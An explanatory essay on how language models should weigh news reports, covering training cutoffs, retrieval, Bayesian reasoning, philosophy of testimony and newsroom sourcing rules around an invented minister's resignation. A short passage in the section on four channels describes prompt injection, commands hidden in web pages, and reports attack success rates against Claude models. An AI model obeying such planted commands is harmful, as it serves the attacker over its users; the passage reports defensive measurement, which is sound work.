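# When language models should assert, relay or withhold reports of recent events

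## How reports of events reach a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them who won an election, or whether a company has collapsed or a minister has resigned. The model has not observed these events, so whatever it outputs about them rests on something that a person or another system wrote first. Philosophers call this kind of material testimony, meaning a statement that a person, outlet or system offers as true and that a hearer may believe on the speaker's word.

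People also depend on testimony for almost everything that happens beyond their immediate surroundings. But someone who hears that a minister has resigned can phone a friend in the ministry or wait for the evening news. A model usually has to answer within seconds, from text whose sources it cannot investigate, and the same model answers many people at once. The problem is what it should do with a report it cannot check itself.

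### How many people get news from AI systems

In surveys from 2026, roughly a tenth to a fifth of adults said they used AI chatbots for news, depending on the question. The largest survey, the Digital News Report of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, questioned almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), put weekly use for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% in 2025. The figure was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Use did not rise in the UK or the US, according to the trade publication Press Gazette.

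The *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, a second survey by the same institute, covered nine countries, including Argentina, France, Japan and the United States. Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 9% of people in the six countries with earlier data now use AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Far more people come across AI answers without looking for them. In the week before the survey, 57% had seen or used one in a search engine.

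The highest figure comes from *News Report 2026* by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 21% of UK adults report using AI tools for news. According to Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults and asked about AI for the first time, and the share among 25- to 34-year-olds was 37%. The 21% figure is compatible with the lower weekly figures because Ofcom asked about the past month and encourages people to count news they came across in passing.

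Many of these users seem to accept the answer without checking it. Simon reports that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted what they got, although only 21% said they use AI because it is more reliable than other sources. The most common reason was convenience, at 64%. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about clicking through to the original story, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through. People misremember such habits, but the figures suggest that about half of these users often read the chatbot's answer instead of the article. Google disables its AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, for certain news queries, particularly on breaking stories.

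### Training text, the cutoff and retrieval

A developer makes a language model by gathering a very large body of text, then training the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts that text well. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, reports on its Transparency Hub that the training data for its recent models includes publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The finished model retains the weights but not the documents. It can often restate a fact that appeared on thousands of pages, but it usually cannot name a page where the fact appeared, and it cannot reread that page.

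A model's training text contains nothing, or almost nothing, from after a date called the training cutoff. Developers rarely make major updates to a released model by training it on newer text. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of how to locate cutoffs, explains that further training is impractical for a large model and can damage what the model learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Each model is therefore out of date when it is released and becomes more so over time. OpenAI's developer page for *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. When OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, on 3 September, the training text was already missing four months of events.

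A single date also makes the cutoff look sharper than it is. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each Claude model. The "training data cutoff" is the end date of the text that Anthropic used, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these were January 2026 and August 2025. The gap probably exists partly because people keep writing about an event for months and years, so the training data includes less about the period just before any cutoff.

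In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and Weller (2024) estimated models' cutoffs by probing them with successive versions of the same source. The "effective cutoff" often differed drastically from the date the developer reported, and it varied between sources within one model. They attributed this to the good deal of old material in new releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and to deduplication procedures that handle near-copies badly. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* describes models that give too early a cutoff and also invent events from long after their real one.

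An event can be in a model's training text and still be missing from its answers. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which put addresses in the former Bình Dương province inside Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models in *ViAdminShift* and found that at least 20 had learned of the reform. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 or more models gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Putting just a date from after the reform before the question raised that share to as much as 100%. These models had learned both sets of provinces but used the old one by default, presumably because far more text describes it.

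Retrieval is the usual remedy for the training cutoff. Software fetches outside documents, usually by web search, and adds them to the model's input. The weights do not change, so the model no longer has those documents when the next conversation begins. Retrieval also requires the search tool to be available, and an administrator can switch it off for a whole organisation, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

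Search can also return old pages along with new ones. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before and after the reform together. Even with the current passage available, small models that had not learned of the reform gave outdated answers to 14–30% of the questions, compared with 0–5% for five models that had learned of it. Those five also differed from the rest in size or provider, so prior knowledge of the reform may explain only part of the difference.

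### Four channels

A report of an event can reach a model through its training text, retrieved pages, the user's message, or the output of other models and tools. What the model can check depends heavily on the route.

A model can check very little of what it reads in training text. It can compare a claim with everything else it learned, which catches claims that contradict well-documented facts. It cannot look up who made the claim or when, and it cannot learn of a correction published after the training cutoff. Anthropic warns in *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* that a model's knowledge is also limited on anything rare, recent or niche, and a fresh news report may be all three. Anthropic tests knowledge from training separately by asking factual questions on 41 subjects with no online lookup, and it marks each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right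 answers than its predecessor and slightly more wrong ones, so it declined less often.

A retrieved page gives the model an outlet's name, a date, the report's exact wording, and perhaps the names of people the reporter quotes. The model can open other pages and compare them, but it cannot interview anyone or be certain that the date or byline is genuine.

An attacker may also hide a command to the model in a web page or an email, a technique known as prompt injection. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5. These figures do not measure whether a model believes false statements on the pages it reads.

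A report in the user's message is harder to assess because the model has only the text. The user may have seen a minister resign, misread a headline, or made the story up to see how the model responds. If the user pastes in a news article, the text alone doesn't show whether someone altered it. The model can search for the same story elsewhere, but finding nothing is weak evidence against a report of an event ten minutes old, because the user may have learned of it before any web page covered it.

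The output of tools and other models varies in how directly it reports an event. A share-price feed is close to an instrument reading, and the model can query it again. A summary from another AI system is a report of what other sources reported. Unless the summary includes those sources, the model that receives it cannot determine whether it is based on ten reports or one. Text written by models also arrives through the other channels, since developers include it in training data and a search may return it.

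### Four responses to one report

Suppose a user asks whether Ana Varga, the transport minister of an invented country, has resigned. The model searches and finds only one story, published an hour ago in a newspaper called the *Courier*. The paper reports, citing two unnamed officials, that Varga resigned this morning. The model finds no statement from the ministry. It could respond in four ways.

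| Response | What it means | What the model would write |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | State the claim as fact in its own voice | "Ana Varga resigned this morning." |
| Relay | Report that a named source makes the claim, without vouching for it | "The *Courier* reports, citing two unnamed officials, that Varga resigned this morning. I found no statement from the ministry." |
| Withhold | State that the claim cannot be confirmed, or decline to repeat it | "I can't confirm whether Varga has resigned." |
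| Deny | State that the claim is false | "Varga has not resigned." |

If Varga is still in office, the assertion that Varga resigned is false, but the statement that the *Courier* reported the resignation is still true as long as the paper published the story. Relaying the report is therefore safer for the model than for the reader, who may remember the resignation but forget that the *Courier* was the source.

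Withholding a report of Varga's resignation is different from denying it, although neither tells the user of a resignation. A denial is a claim about the world, so it needs evidence just as an assertion does, such as a ministry statement or footage of Varga chairing a meeting that afternoon. A model that has only its training text, in which Varga is the minister, has no such evidence. Treating that old fact as proof that nothing has changed leads to errors like those of January 2026, when chatbots denied that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

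### Confidence and evidence

The choice among the four responses depends partly on how likely the report is to be true. Probability here means a degree of confidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Odds express the same confidence by comparing the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

Bayes' rule gives the change in those odds when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

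posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, the rule reads:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose Varga has been in trouble all week, and before the story appeared the odds that she would resign by this afternoon were 1 to 4. Suppose too that the *Courier* had a 40% chance of running such a story by now if she had resigned, and a 5% chance if she had not. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 5, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so the probability that she has resigned is about 67%.

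Counting cases gives the same result. In 100 such afternoons, the minister resigns on 20, and the paper reports it on 8 of those. On the other 80 she stays, but the paper wrongly reports a resignation on 4. That makes 12 stories, 8 of them true. A model that saw the story would be wrong one time in three if it asserted the resignation and two times in three if it denied it.

How strongly a report supports a claim depends as much on how likely the report would be if the claim were false as on how likely it would be if the claim were true. A gossip account that announces some minister's resignation every day would have posted about this one whether or not it happened. The likelihood ratio of its post is therefore close to 1, and the post should barely change the odds that the minister resigned.

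The same reasoning applies to the absence of a report. If Varga had resigned yesterday, a web search today would almost certainly find coverage, so an empty search is strong evidence that she did not. A model without search, whose training text ends months earlier, would have no record of a resignation whether or not it happened. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the missing record gives the model no grounds for denying that she resigned.

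In practice, the model has to estimate both the prior and the likelihood ratio. One test of the resulting confidence is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of such statements that prove true. For example, about two in three of the reports to which a model gives 67% confidence should be correct.

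## Whether to believe a report by default

A model often has to judge a report without knowing anything about who made it. The user may be a stranger, or the page may come from a website that barely appears in the training text. The model then needs a default way to treat reports it has no particular reason to trust or doubt. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about the right default for people. Reductionists hold that hearers need positive reasons to believe what others tell them, and that those reasons must not rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists hold that hearers may believe a report unless they have a reason not to.

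Believing a report here means treating it as true when working out what to write, which a model can do whether or not it has a mind.

### Trust that comes from experience

The reductionist position goes back to David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume argued that people trust witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Experience has also taught them that memory is fairly dependable, that most people lean towards honesty, and that liars feel shame when caught. Without these discoveries, he argued, nobody would trust testimony at all.

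If trust comes from experience, it should vary with experience. Hume is suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, have a stake in what they say, or speak with hesitation or too much force. Some kinds of report deserve little trust whoever makes them. Hume's example is the rumour, common in country towns, that two young people of equal rank will marry because they have been seen together twice. Sensible people ignore it until they have better evidence. Hume's argument about miracles, in the same essay, starts from the same idea.

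The broadest version of this view is global reductionism. When a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer reasons that most of what people say is true, so the friend probably has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* credits C. A. J. Coady with the main objection, that nobody can establish that most of what people say is true without circular reasoning. A hearer who checks Alice's word by asking Bill must then check Bill's word, perhaps by asking Carly, whose word needs checking too. Hume's reasoning was also circular. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady found several places where the experience Hume cites came from other people.

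James Van Cleve replies that ordinary life supplies thousands of direct checks, such as finding beer in the fridge after someone said it was there. These checks cover only a small part of what a person believes, but Van Cleve thinks what matters is the share that came out right. Tomoji Shogenji adds that people also test testimony without meaning to, because many everyday expectations rest partly on what others have said, and each one that comes true adds a little support for trusting testimony. These replies answer the charge of circularity fairly well, but they do less to show that the accuracy of testimony about everyday matters supports belief in reports about government ministers.

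### Fricker's demand that hearers monitor speakers

*Against Gullibility* (Elizabeth Fricker, 1994) accepts that a global reduction is hopeless but argues that nobody needs one. Speakers are right about some subjects far more often than others, so it makes little sense to generalise about testimony as a whole. The hearer only has to establish that a particular speaker is trustworthy in making a particular statement, a position called local reductionism.

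Fricker divides trustworthiness into two conditions. The statement must be sincere, and the speaker must be competent on the point, meaning that if the speaker sincerely asserted it, it would be true. When both conditions hold, the statement must be true. A reporter who writes that a minister has resigned could fail the sincerity condition by inventing the story, or the competence condition by believing a bad source.

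The hearer's evidence also has to be about the speaker. Someone who already knows that the minister has resigned can tell that the reporter is right, but has not learned it from the reporter.

Fricker wants hearers to monitor speakers continually, staying alert enough to notice signs of dishonesty or error, but without fully vetting each speaker. A hearer who does this may assume by default that the speaker is sincere, unless there are symptoms of deceit. The hearer may also assume by default that the speaker is competent, but only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own name, where they work or what they had for breakfast. People are often wrong on many other subjects, so there the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

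Critics object that this asks too much. A traveller in a new country who asks a passer-by for directions to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing nothing about the passer-by. Tim Kenyon replies that the traveller can draw on the context instead. Presumably the context includes the fact that few people have any reason to lie about where a hotel is.

Kourken Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) disputes the assumption that hearers can spot liars by watching them. Three reviews of lie-detection experiments put average accuracy between 54% and 57%, compared with about 50% for guessing. By Bayes' rule, an impression of honesty that is this unreliable should barely change a hearer's confidence. Suppose that 90% of the statements a hearer meets are honest (odds of 9 to 1) and that the hearer classifies both honest and dishonest statements correctly 57% of the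 time. An impression of honesty then has a likelihood ratio of 57 to 43, or about 1.3. This raises the odds to about 12 to 1, and the probability that the statement is honest from 90% to 92%.

Michaelian concludes that monitoring for dishonesty is about as reliable as blind trust. This criticism mostly doesn't address the other half of Fricker's account, in which hearers judge a speaker's competence from what they already know about the speaker.

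### A presumption in favour of belief

In *The Philosophy of Reid*, a collection that includes the *Inquiry* of 1764, Thomas Reid claimed that God had given people two complementary dispositions. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth, which operates even in the greatest liars, who tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what others say. Reid argued that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow with age, and small children would believe nobody and learn nothing. But children believe almost everything and become more selective with experience.

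This is good evidence about where trust comes from, but weaker evidence that trust is justified, because people could also be born with a disposition that misleads them. Credulity serves children well because the people around them mostly tell the truth, so Reid's default depends on how honest the people around a hearer are. Reid also expects adults to reject some testimony, and to give far more weight to several disinterested witnesses who could not have colluded. Reid and Hume differ very little on how an experienced adult should treat a suspicious witness.

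Tyler Burge tried to justify the presumption without appealing to experience. He argued that an intelligible statement presented as true is a sign of a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth, so the hearer is entitled to accept the statement unless something counts against it. One objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a rational source may still reason badly. The argument would apply equally in a world where most speakers were mistaken, and hearers there should surely not believe them.

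Coady argues that anyone who understands a language must already take its speakers to be mostly right. His example is visitors to Mars, who could not learn the Martians' language without assuming that the Martians' words usually fit the things around them. Peter Graham replies by imagining people who are honest and understand each other perfectly, but whose perception or memory fails them about anything beyond their immediate surroundings. Their language would be easy to interpret, but most of what they said about distant events would be false. This seems a serious problem for using Coady's argument to defend believing news, which is mostly about distant events.

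Anti-reductionists all accept that some reasons, which philosophers call defeaters, cancel the presumption. The strength of the presumption depends on what counts as a defeater. As Fricker points out, the right to believe a report is much broader if only strong evidence of untrustworthiness can cancel it than if any doubt can.

Defeaters also differ in how they relate to the hearer:

- A doxastic defeater is something the hearer already believes, for example that the minister chaired a meeting after the supposed resignation.
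- A normative defeater is something the hearer would believe if it had done its duty. A correction that a quick search would have turned up is a plausible case.
- A factual defeater counts simply because it is true. In the standard example, a driver happens to look at the only real barn in a district full of fake ones. A reader who lands by luck on the one genuine news page among many imitations is in a similar position, though some philosophers doubt that luck of this kind undermines a belief.

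### Gullibility, children and scepticism

Fricker calls the presumption "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is a notebook that aliens drop on their way past Earth. It appears to report, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but also has no reason to think that the words mean what they seem to mean or that the aliens were not being ironic. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the report, but some anti-reductionists disagree.

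Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson give the better answer that anti-reductionists can also require hearers to watch for signs of untrustworthiness. This brings the two sides close together, but they can still disagree about what to do when a hearer watches and finds none. Even Fricker then believes that the speaker is sincere. The remaining disagreement is about whether to assume that the speaker is competent on subjects that people often get wrong. Those subjects include much political and military news, so the disagreement still matters there.

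A related argument, adapted from Laurence BonJour, is that anti-reductionism is an unstable compromise. If evidence that a speaker is unreliable can undermine a belief, then having no evidence that the speaker is reliable should undermine it too. Christopher Green replies that fraud law treats these two situations differently. Victims lose their case if they had reason to doubt the fraudster, but not if they merely had no reason to trust the fraudster. I don't think this settles much about belief, because a court may also want to discourage fraud, whatever evidence the victim had.

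The main objection to reductionism concerns young children. A five-year-old whose father says that Australia is a large country seems to learn something, but has hardly any record of the father's accuracy on geography. Van Cleve accepts that such beliefs are justified only in a practical sense. Lackey argues that anti-reductionists face the same difficulty, because a child who cannot weigh reasons for trust cannot weigh defeaters either. Goldberg suggests that parents and other caretakers filter out bad testimony for the child.

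Fricker later exempted children and kept the requirement for adults. That looks like the most sensible solution, but in adopting it she concedes that some hearers may begin by trusting.

Critics also say that reductionism leads to scepticism. Few people have personally confirmed anything in history or medicine, so they know very little about either if their reasons may not rest on testimony. Fricker can reply that hearers may rely on what they have learned from others, as long as their evidence about a speaker does not depend on that speaker's own word. This requirement is weaker than that of reductionism as usually defined, and adults can often meet it. But it allows testimony to support other testimony, so a widely shared error could survive every check.

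### Mixed views and the cost of error

Lackey's own position, which Lackey calls dualism, places requirements on both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable. A hearer, such as a language model, can therefore do everything right and still end up with an unjustified belief, because it does not control whether the speaker is reliable.

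On another mixed view, the presumption lapses when a mistake would be costly. Suppose a hearer gains B by relying on a report that is true and loses C by relying on one that is false. If p is the probability that the report is true, relying on it pays on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If the loss from believing a false report equals the gain from believing a true one, a probability above 50% is enough. If the loss is 19 times the gain, the hearer needs a probability above 95%. A stranger's word might be enough for choosing a restaurant but not for choosing the dose of a medicine.

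The problem with this as a theory of belief is that the harm an error would cause does not make the report less likely to be true. A hearer can keep the same degree of confidence and act more cautiously. That seems better for a model, because otherwise its estimate of whether a bridge had collapsed would depend on whether the user planned to drive over it. High stakes do give the model a good reason to look for more evidence.

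### What changes when the hearer is a model

A model that reads text cannot hear a hesitant voice or see a nervous smile, but if the lie-detection studies are right, such cues would barely help it detect lies. Michaelian also notes that people discover lies outside the laboratory by other methods, and is less gloomy about testimony for that reason. A model with search can compare a story with documents and other people's accounts in seconds, without seeing the speaker.

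A model's sources are a bigger problem. Michaelian treats gullibility as relative to an environment, so the same habit can be harmless in one place and foolish in another. A hearer who believes everything makes one mistake per 100 statements where 99% are true, and 40 where only 60% are. Reid's ratio of a hundred truths for every lie may be about right for family and neighbours, but it is far too generous for a model that strangers can reach, some of whom write pages specifically to mislead it. A deceiver can also reword a false report and try again in a new conversation, where the model may have no memory of the earlier attempt. If one deceiver can exploit a default, others who learn of it can too.

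Burge's argument is also much weaker now, because a program can produce any amount of fluent, intelligible text without anyone behind it who believes what it says. An intelligible sentence that appears to state a fact is therefore only weak evidence that a reasoning person stands behind it.

In some respects a model is better placed than any human hearer to judge reports. Its training text includes old news reports alongside the court judgments, election results and retractions that followed them. This resembles the experience that Hume thought trust should rest on, but there is much more of it. However, all of it is testimony. Van Cleve could check a report by opening the fridge, whereas a model that has only text can do no more than compare earlier reports with later ones.

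A model therefore cannot meet the strict reductionist condition, except on matters it can work out for itself, such as arithmetic. It can often meet Fricker's condition, because its information about the *Courier*, the newspaper that reported Ana Varga's resignation, can come from other sources. But less is on record about a local radio station than about a famous newspaper, and an outlet may have changed owners since the training cutoff.

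Developers and search companies do some of the work of Goldberg's caretakers when they filter out bad pages, but they can do much less about a page published ten minutes ago or about what a user types. All this counts against having models believe all reports by default. Fricker's approach, with a default that varies by subject and speaker, suits them better.

### When the source should make no difference

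A model should sometimes ignore who is making a claim. Michele Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which proposes explicit rules for how AI systems form and express beliefs, distinguishes verification contexts from testimonial ones. A mathematical proof or a transparent demonstration belongs to a verification context, where the reasoning is open to inspection and the author's identity adds nothing. In a testimonial context, the hearer cannot check the claim directly, so who makes it and why are part of the evidence. Many cases are mixed, such as a valid argument with premises about events. Loi would have the model judge the logic without regard to the source, judge the premises partly by the source, and tell the user how it judged each part.

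Loi's experiments suggest that models do not separate these questions. In a preregistered study, five chat systems and one automated evaluator gave 2,976 ratings to fixed texts attributed to different sources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.742 and 0.721, respectively. A constant dislike of CODEPINK would have produced the same gap for both arguments. The model's written evaluation included doubts about whether CODEPINK had made the national-security argument, and Loi thinks these doubts lowered the score for the argument itself. GPT-4o and the evaluator showed only small effects of this kind.

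In an earlier exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite rules in different conversations. In one it wrote that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, and in another that considering the source was important.

Loi's distinction seems right to me, and it matters a great deal for news. A false attribution weakens a report, though it leaves an argument just as good. If the *Courier* never published the story about Varga, we lose the main reason to believe it.

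However, the boundary depends on what the hearer can check as well as on the subject. A long proof is testimony to a reader who cannot follow it, and a claim about a share price becomes checkable once a model can query the exchange. The experiments measured ratings of arguments, so they do not show how well models judge news sources. They also did not include a version of each text without a name, so they cannot show whether one name lowered a rating or the other raised it.

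Loi would also give extra credence to statements that go against the speaker's interests, as when a politician criticises their own party. The likelihood ratio explains why this can be reasonable. A paper loyal to Varga's government would be unlikely to print a false story of the resignation, so its report is stronger evidence than the same story in an opposition paper. Loi attaches conditions, including that the attribution is genuine and that the statement really does go against the speaker's interests. Genuine attribution is especially important online, because a forger who understood the rule would put the story under the loyal paper's name.

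Loi also argues for general procedures over a fixed set of rules, saying that nobody could specify in advance how bad every departure from an expected position would be. The distinction between verification and testimony does not depend on that argument, since a fixed rule could include the distinction too.

### A remark, a news report and an anonymous post

Suppose a user writes that they work nights at a hospital and that today's shift is off. Fricker's defaults fit this case well. People nearly always know where they work, and few would gain anything by lying to a chatbot about it. The model should believe the remark unless something else in the conversation conflicts with it.

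If the user adds that the shift is off because the health minister has resigned, the default does not cover the resignation. The user is an authority on the shift but is probably repeating what someone else said about the minister. The default is also weaker when the user would gain from being believed, as when a person says they are a pharmacist to get advice that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Hume's warning about witnesses with an interest in what they affirm applies to such users.

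A retrieved news report needs more support. An established newspaper has a reputation to lose, so the model can usually assume that the reporter is sincere. Whether it can also assume competence depends on the story. The result of a scheduled vote is hard to get wrong, so the model can believe a known paper's report of it with little further checking. A report that an official has resigned, based on two unnamed sources, is easier to get wrong, so the model should consider what it knows about the accuracy of similar stories in that paper. If it has never come across the paper, a professional-looking page and a plausible name are weak evidence that the report is reliable.

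A model should not presume that an anonymous post is true. Hume thought that the fear of shame helps to keep witnesses honest, and an anonymous author has little reason to fear it. The model also has no track record to consult and usually can't tell whether the author was in a position to know. But these aren't reasons to disbelieve the post either. Without other evidence, it should leave the model's estimate of the claim's probability roughly unchanged, though it may be a good reason to run a search. If the post includes a photograph of a resignation letter, the model can check the letter's date and wording against other documents, but it still has only an unknown person's word that Varga signed it.

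## What newsrooms require before publishing a report

News organisations receive unconfirmed reports all day, and the larger ones have written rules for deciding which to publish. Reuters and the Associated Press (AP), news agencies that sell their stories to other outlets, both have detailed codes. They have good reason to be careful, because their customers may repeat an error within minutes. The codes describe what journalists should do, but they are not evidence of how often journalists follow the rules or how many errors the rules prevent.

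### First-hand, named and unnamed sources

According to Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the best source on an event is generally a Reuters journalist who witnessed it or a Reuters camera that recorded it. Otherwise, Reuters usually prefers named sources, because they are responsible for what they say. Journalists may use an unnamed source for information of market or public interest that nobody will give on the record, but they should then weigh the source's track record, position and motive. These factors largely overlap with Fricker's two conditions, since a source's position affects competence and a motive may affect sincerity.

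The Associated Press's statement of news values and principles (2024) sets three conditions for using anonymous material. The material must be information vital to the story, not opinion or speculation. The agency must have no other way of getting it. The source must be reliable and in a position to know directly. A manager has to learn the source's identity and approve the material before an editor uses it. The story must explain why the source wanted anonymity and describe the source as fully as possible, so a reporter may write "a senior official in the British Foreign Office" but never just "a source".

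### When one source is enough

Journalists often speak of a two-source rule. According to the training site Media Helping Media, most major news organisations want "two reliable and independent sources" before they confirm that something has happened. The Reuters and Associated Press codes don't go quite that far. Reuters tells its journalists only that two or more sources are better than one. The Associated Press routinely requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous, and holds the story while reporters try to reach additional sources. That requirement does not apply if Ana Varga's ministry announces the resignation in a signed statement.

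Both agencies make exceptions for a single anonymous source, but on different grounds. The AP requires an authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that nobody could question its accuracy. Reuters requires credible information from a trusted source with direct knowledge, and the story must go through a special authorisation procedure. If the only source were the clerk who typed Varga's resignation letter, a Reuters editor who trusted the clerk could approve the story. An AP editor probably could not, however detailed the account, because a clerk is unlikely to count as an authoritative figure.

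A second source is useful only if it adds something to the first. The Associated Press' *When is it ok to use anonymous sources* specifies more than one *independent* source, since two officials who heard the news from the same colleague may count as one.

A BBC guide from the 2000s for its news website treated the corporation's own correspondents as reliable single sources. It gave the same status to an AP report on a White House statement. An agency is unlikely to misreport a text it has in front of it. Editors had to take great care with other reports from a single agency and attribute them clearly. Separate internal BBC guidance allowed some stories to rely only on the Press Association, the British national agency, as long as the BBC named it.

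The BBC's current guidelines took effect on 1 September 2025. They put the chapter on impartiality before the one on accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. This order need not change how much evidence a story requires.

### Attribution and material from witnesses

AP journalists must attribute any disputable fact that the agency did not witness, gather or confirm itself. The attribution belongs in the same sentence as the fact. Reuters forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one, and tells them to be explicit about what they don't know. The Online News Association's *Sources* recommends telling the audience about a source's possible motives, and the AP requires this when it is relevant.

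Both agencies apply their usual standards to material from the internet. Before using a picture or video, the Associated Press must be certain that the material is accurate and unmanipulated and "shows what it is said to show". The last condition matters most for old footage. A genuine video of Varga carrying boxes out of the ministry would fail it if someone had filmed the video during an office move last year. Reuters journalists may use material from the internet only if they can verify where it came from, and they should consider whether anyone who contacts them is an imposter. The AP bans quoting social media posts when it does not know who wrote them.

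### Corrections

The Associated Press labels every correction as a correction, and its staff may not call a factual correction a "clarification" or a "minor edit". When the error is from a previous day, the agency asks customers who published it to carry the correction too. According to its *Telling the Story*, the agency overwrites the earlier version of a live online story and sends a separate corrective story when the error warrants one. Reuters asks for prompt, clear and comprehensive corrections but gives less detail about their form.

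British broadcasters also answer to the regulator Ofcom. In February 2021 a reporter on the BBC's *News at Six* wrongly claimed that Alex Salmond, a former First Minister of Scotland, thought Nicola Sturgeon should resign from that office. Salmond had declined to say what the consequences should be. The BBC noted the error on its website and the reporter posted a clarification on Twitter, according to Press Gazette. In its ruling *BBC News at Six* (2022), Ofcom found a breach of its rules because the BBC had not corrected the mistake on air. Viewers who heard the claim may never have looked at the website.

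Standards can also vary within one organisation's coverage of a single event. *Ofcom Opinion determines BBC News online article breached BBC Editorial Guidelines* (Wilkins, 2023) describes two BBC reports on an antisemitic attack on Jewish students. Ofcom concluded that the online article breached the BBC's guidelines on accuracy and impartiality, but that the broadcast did not break Ofcom's rules.

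### A breaking story from first alert to confirmation

Applied to the Varga story, the agencies' rules produce roughly the following sequence. The wording at each stage is invented.

1. **An anonymous post claims that Varga has resigned.** The agency publishes nothing, and AP staff may not pass the rumour on through their own social media accounts. A reporter calls the ministry. Reuters makes an exception when a rumour is moving a financial market so fast and so violently that it cannot wait to check. It could then write: "Rail shares fell sharply on rumours that the transport minister had resigned. Reuters could not immediately verify them."

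2. **The *Courier* reports the resignation, citing two unnamed officials.** The AP may repeat another outlet's anonymous report only if the story is truly significant and a manager approves. Its reporters must also seek comment and try in good faith to get the information on the record, or at least to confirm it. If editors still have doubts, they should hold the story. If they publish, they must name the *Courier* and include its description of the sources: "Transport Minister Ana Varga has resigned, the *Courier* reported, citing two officials it did not name. The ministry did not respond to a request for comment."

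3. **One official confirms it to the agency's own reporter but refuses to be named.** The AP would normally wait for another source. Reuters could publish if the official is trusted and knows directly, and if the story gets special authorisation: "Varga has resigned, said a senior ministry official with direct knowledge of the decision."

4. **A second official confirms it independently.** The AP can now run its own story: "Varga has resigned, according to two senior ministry officials, who spoke on condition of anonymity because the ministry had not announced the decision."

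5. **The ministry issues a statement.** The agency replaces the anonymous officials with a named source: "Varga resigned on Tuesday, the ministry said." If its reporter watched Varga announce the resignation, it can drop the attribution and write "Varga resigned on Tuesday."

If Varga turns out to be still in office, the agency publishes a correction.

### When NPR reported a retirement too early

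On 30 June 2026, the last day of the US Supreme Court's session, National Public Radio (NPR) wrongly reported that Justice Samuel Alito was retiring. The article was by Nina Totenberg, NPR's veteran Supreme Court reporter. NPR quickly withdrew it, according to *NPR retracts article incorrectly reporting Justice Alito's retirement, citing 'misunderstanding'* (Noveck, 2026). An editor's note acknowledged that neither Alito nor the court's public information office had announced a retirement.

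NPR broke the most basic rule in the agency codes, which Reuters words as "It's better to be late than wrong." The word "misunderstanding" does not identify which check failed. Outlets often report departures before they are officially announced, which is not improper in itself. But without an announcement, the story depended on NPR understanding its information correctly. A second source with direct knowledge would probably have exposed the mistake.

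While the article was online, a model searching for news of Alito could have found it. The report came from an experienced specialist at a major outlet, so very little about its origin would have suggested an error. The retraction might also have confused a careless reader, because the web address of NPR's *Editor's note* (2026) still contains the words "Samuel Alito retires".

### What the rules assume, and what a model lacks

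Most of the steps in the Varga story require a reporter who can telephone someone. A model with only a search tool cannot ask the ministry a question. It can look for a published statement, but that is a weaker check, because a press officer might deny by phone a rumour that the ministry would never mention on its website.

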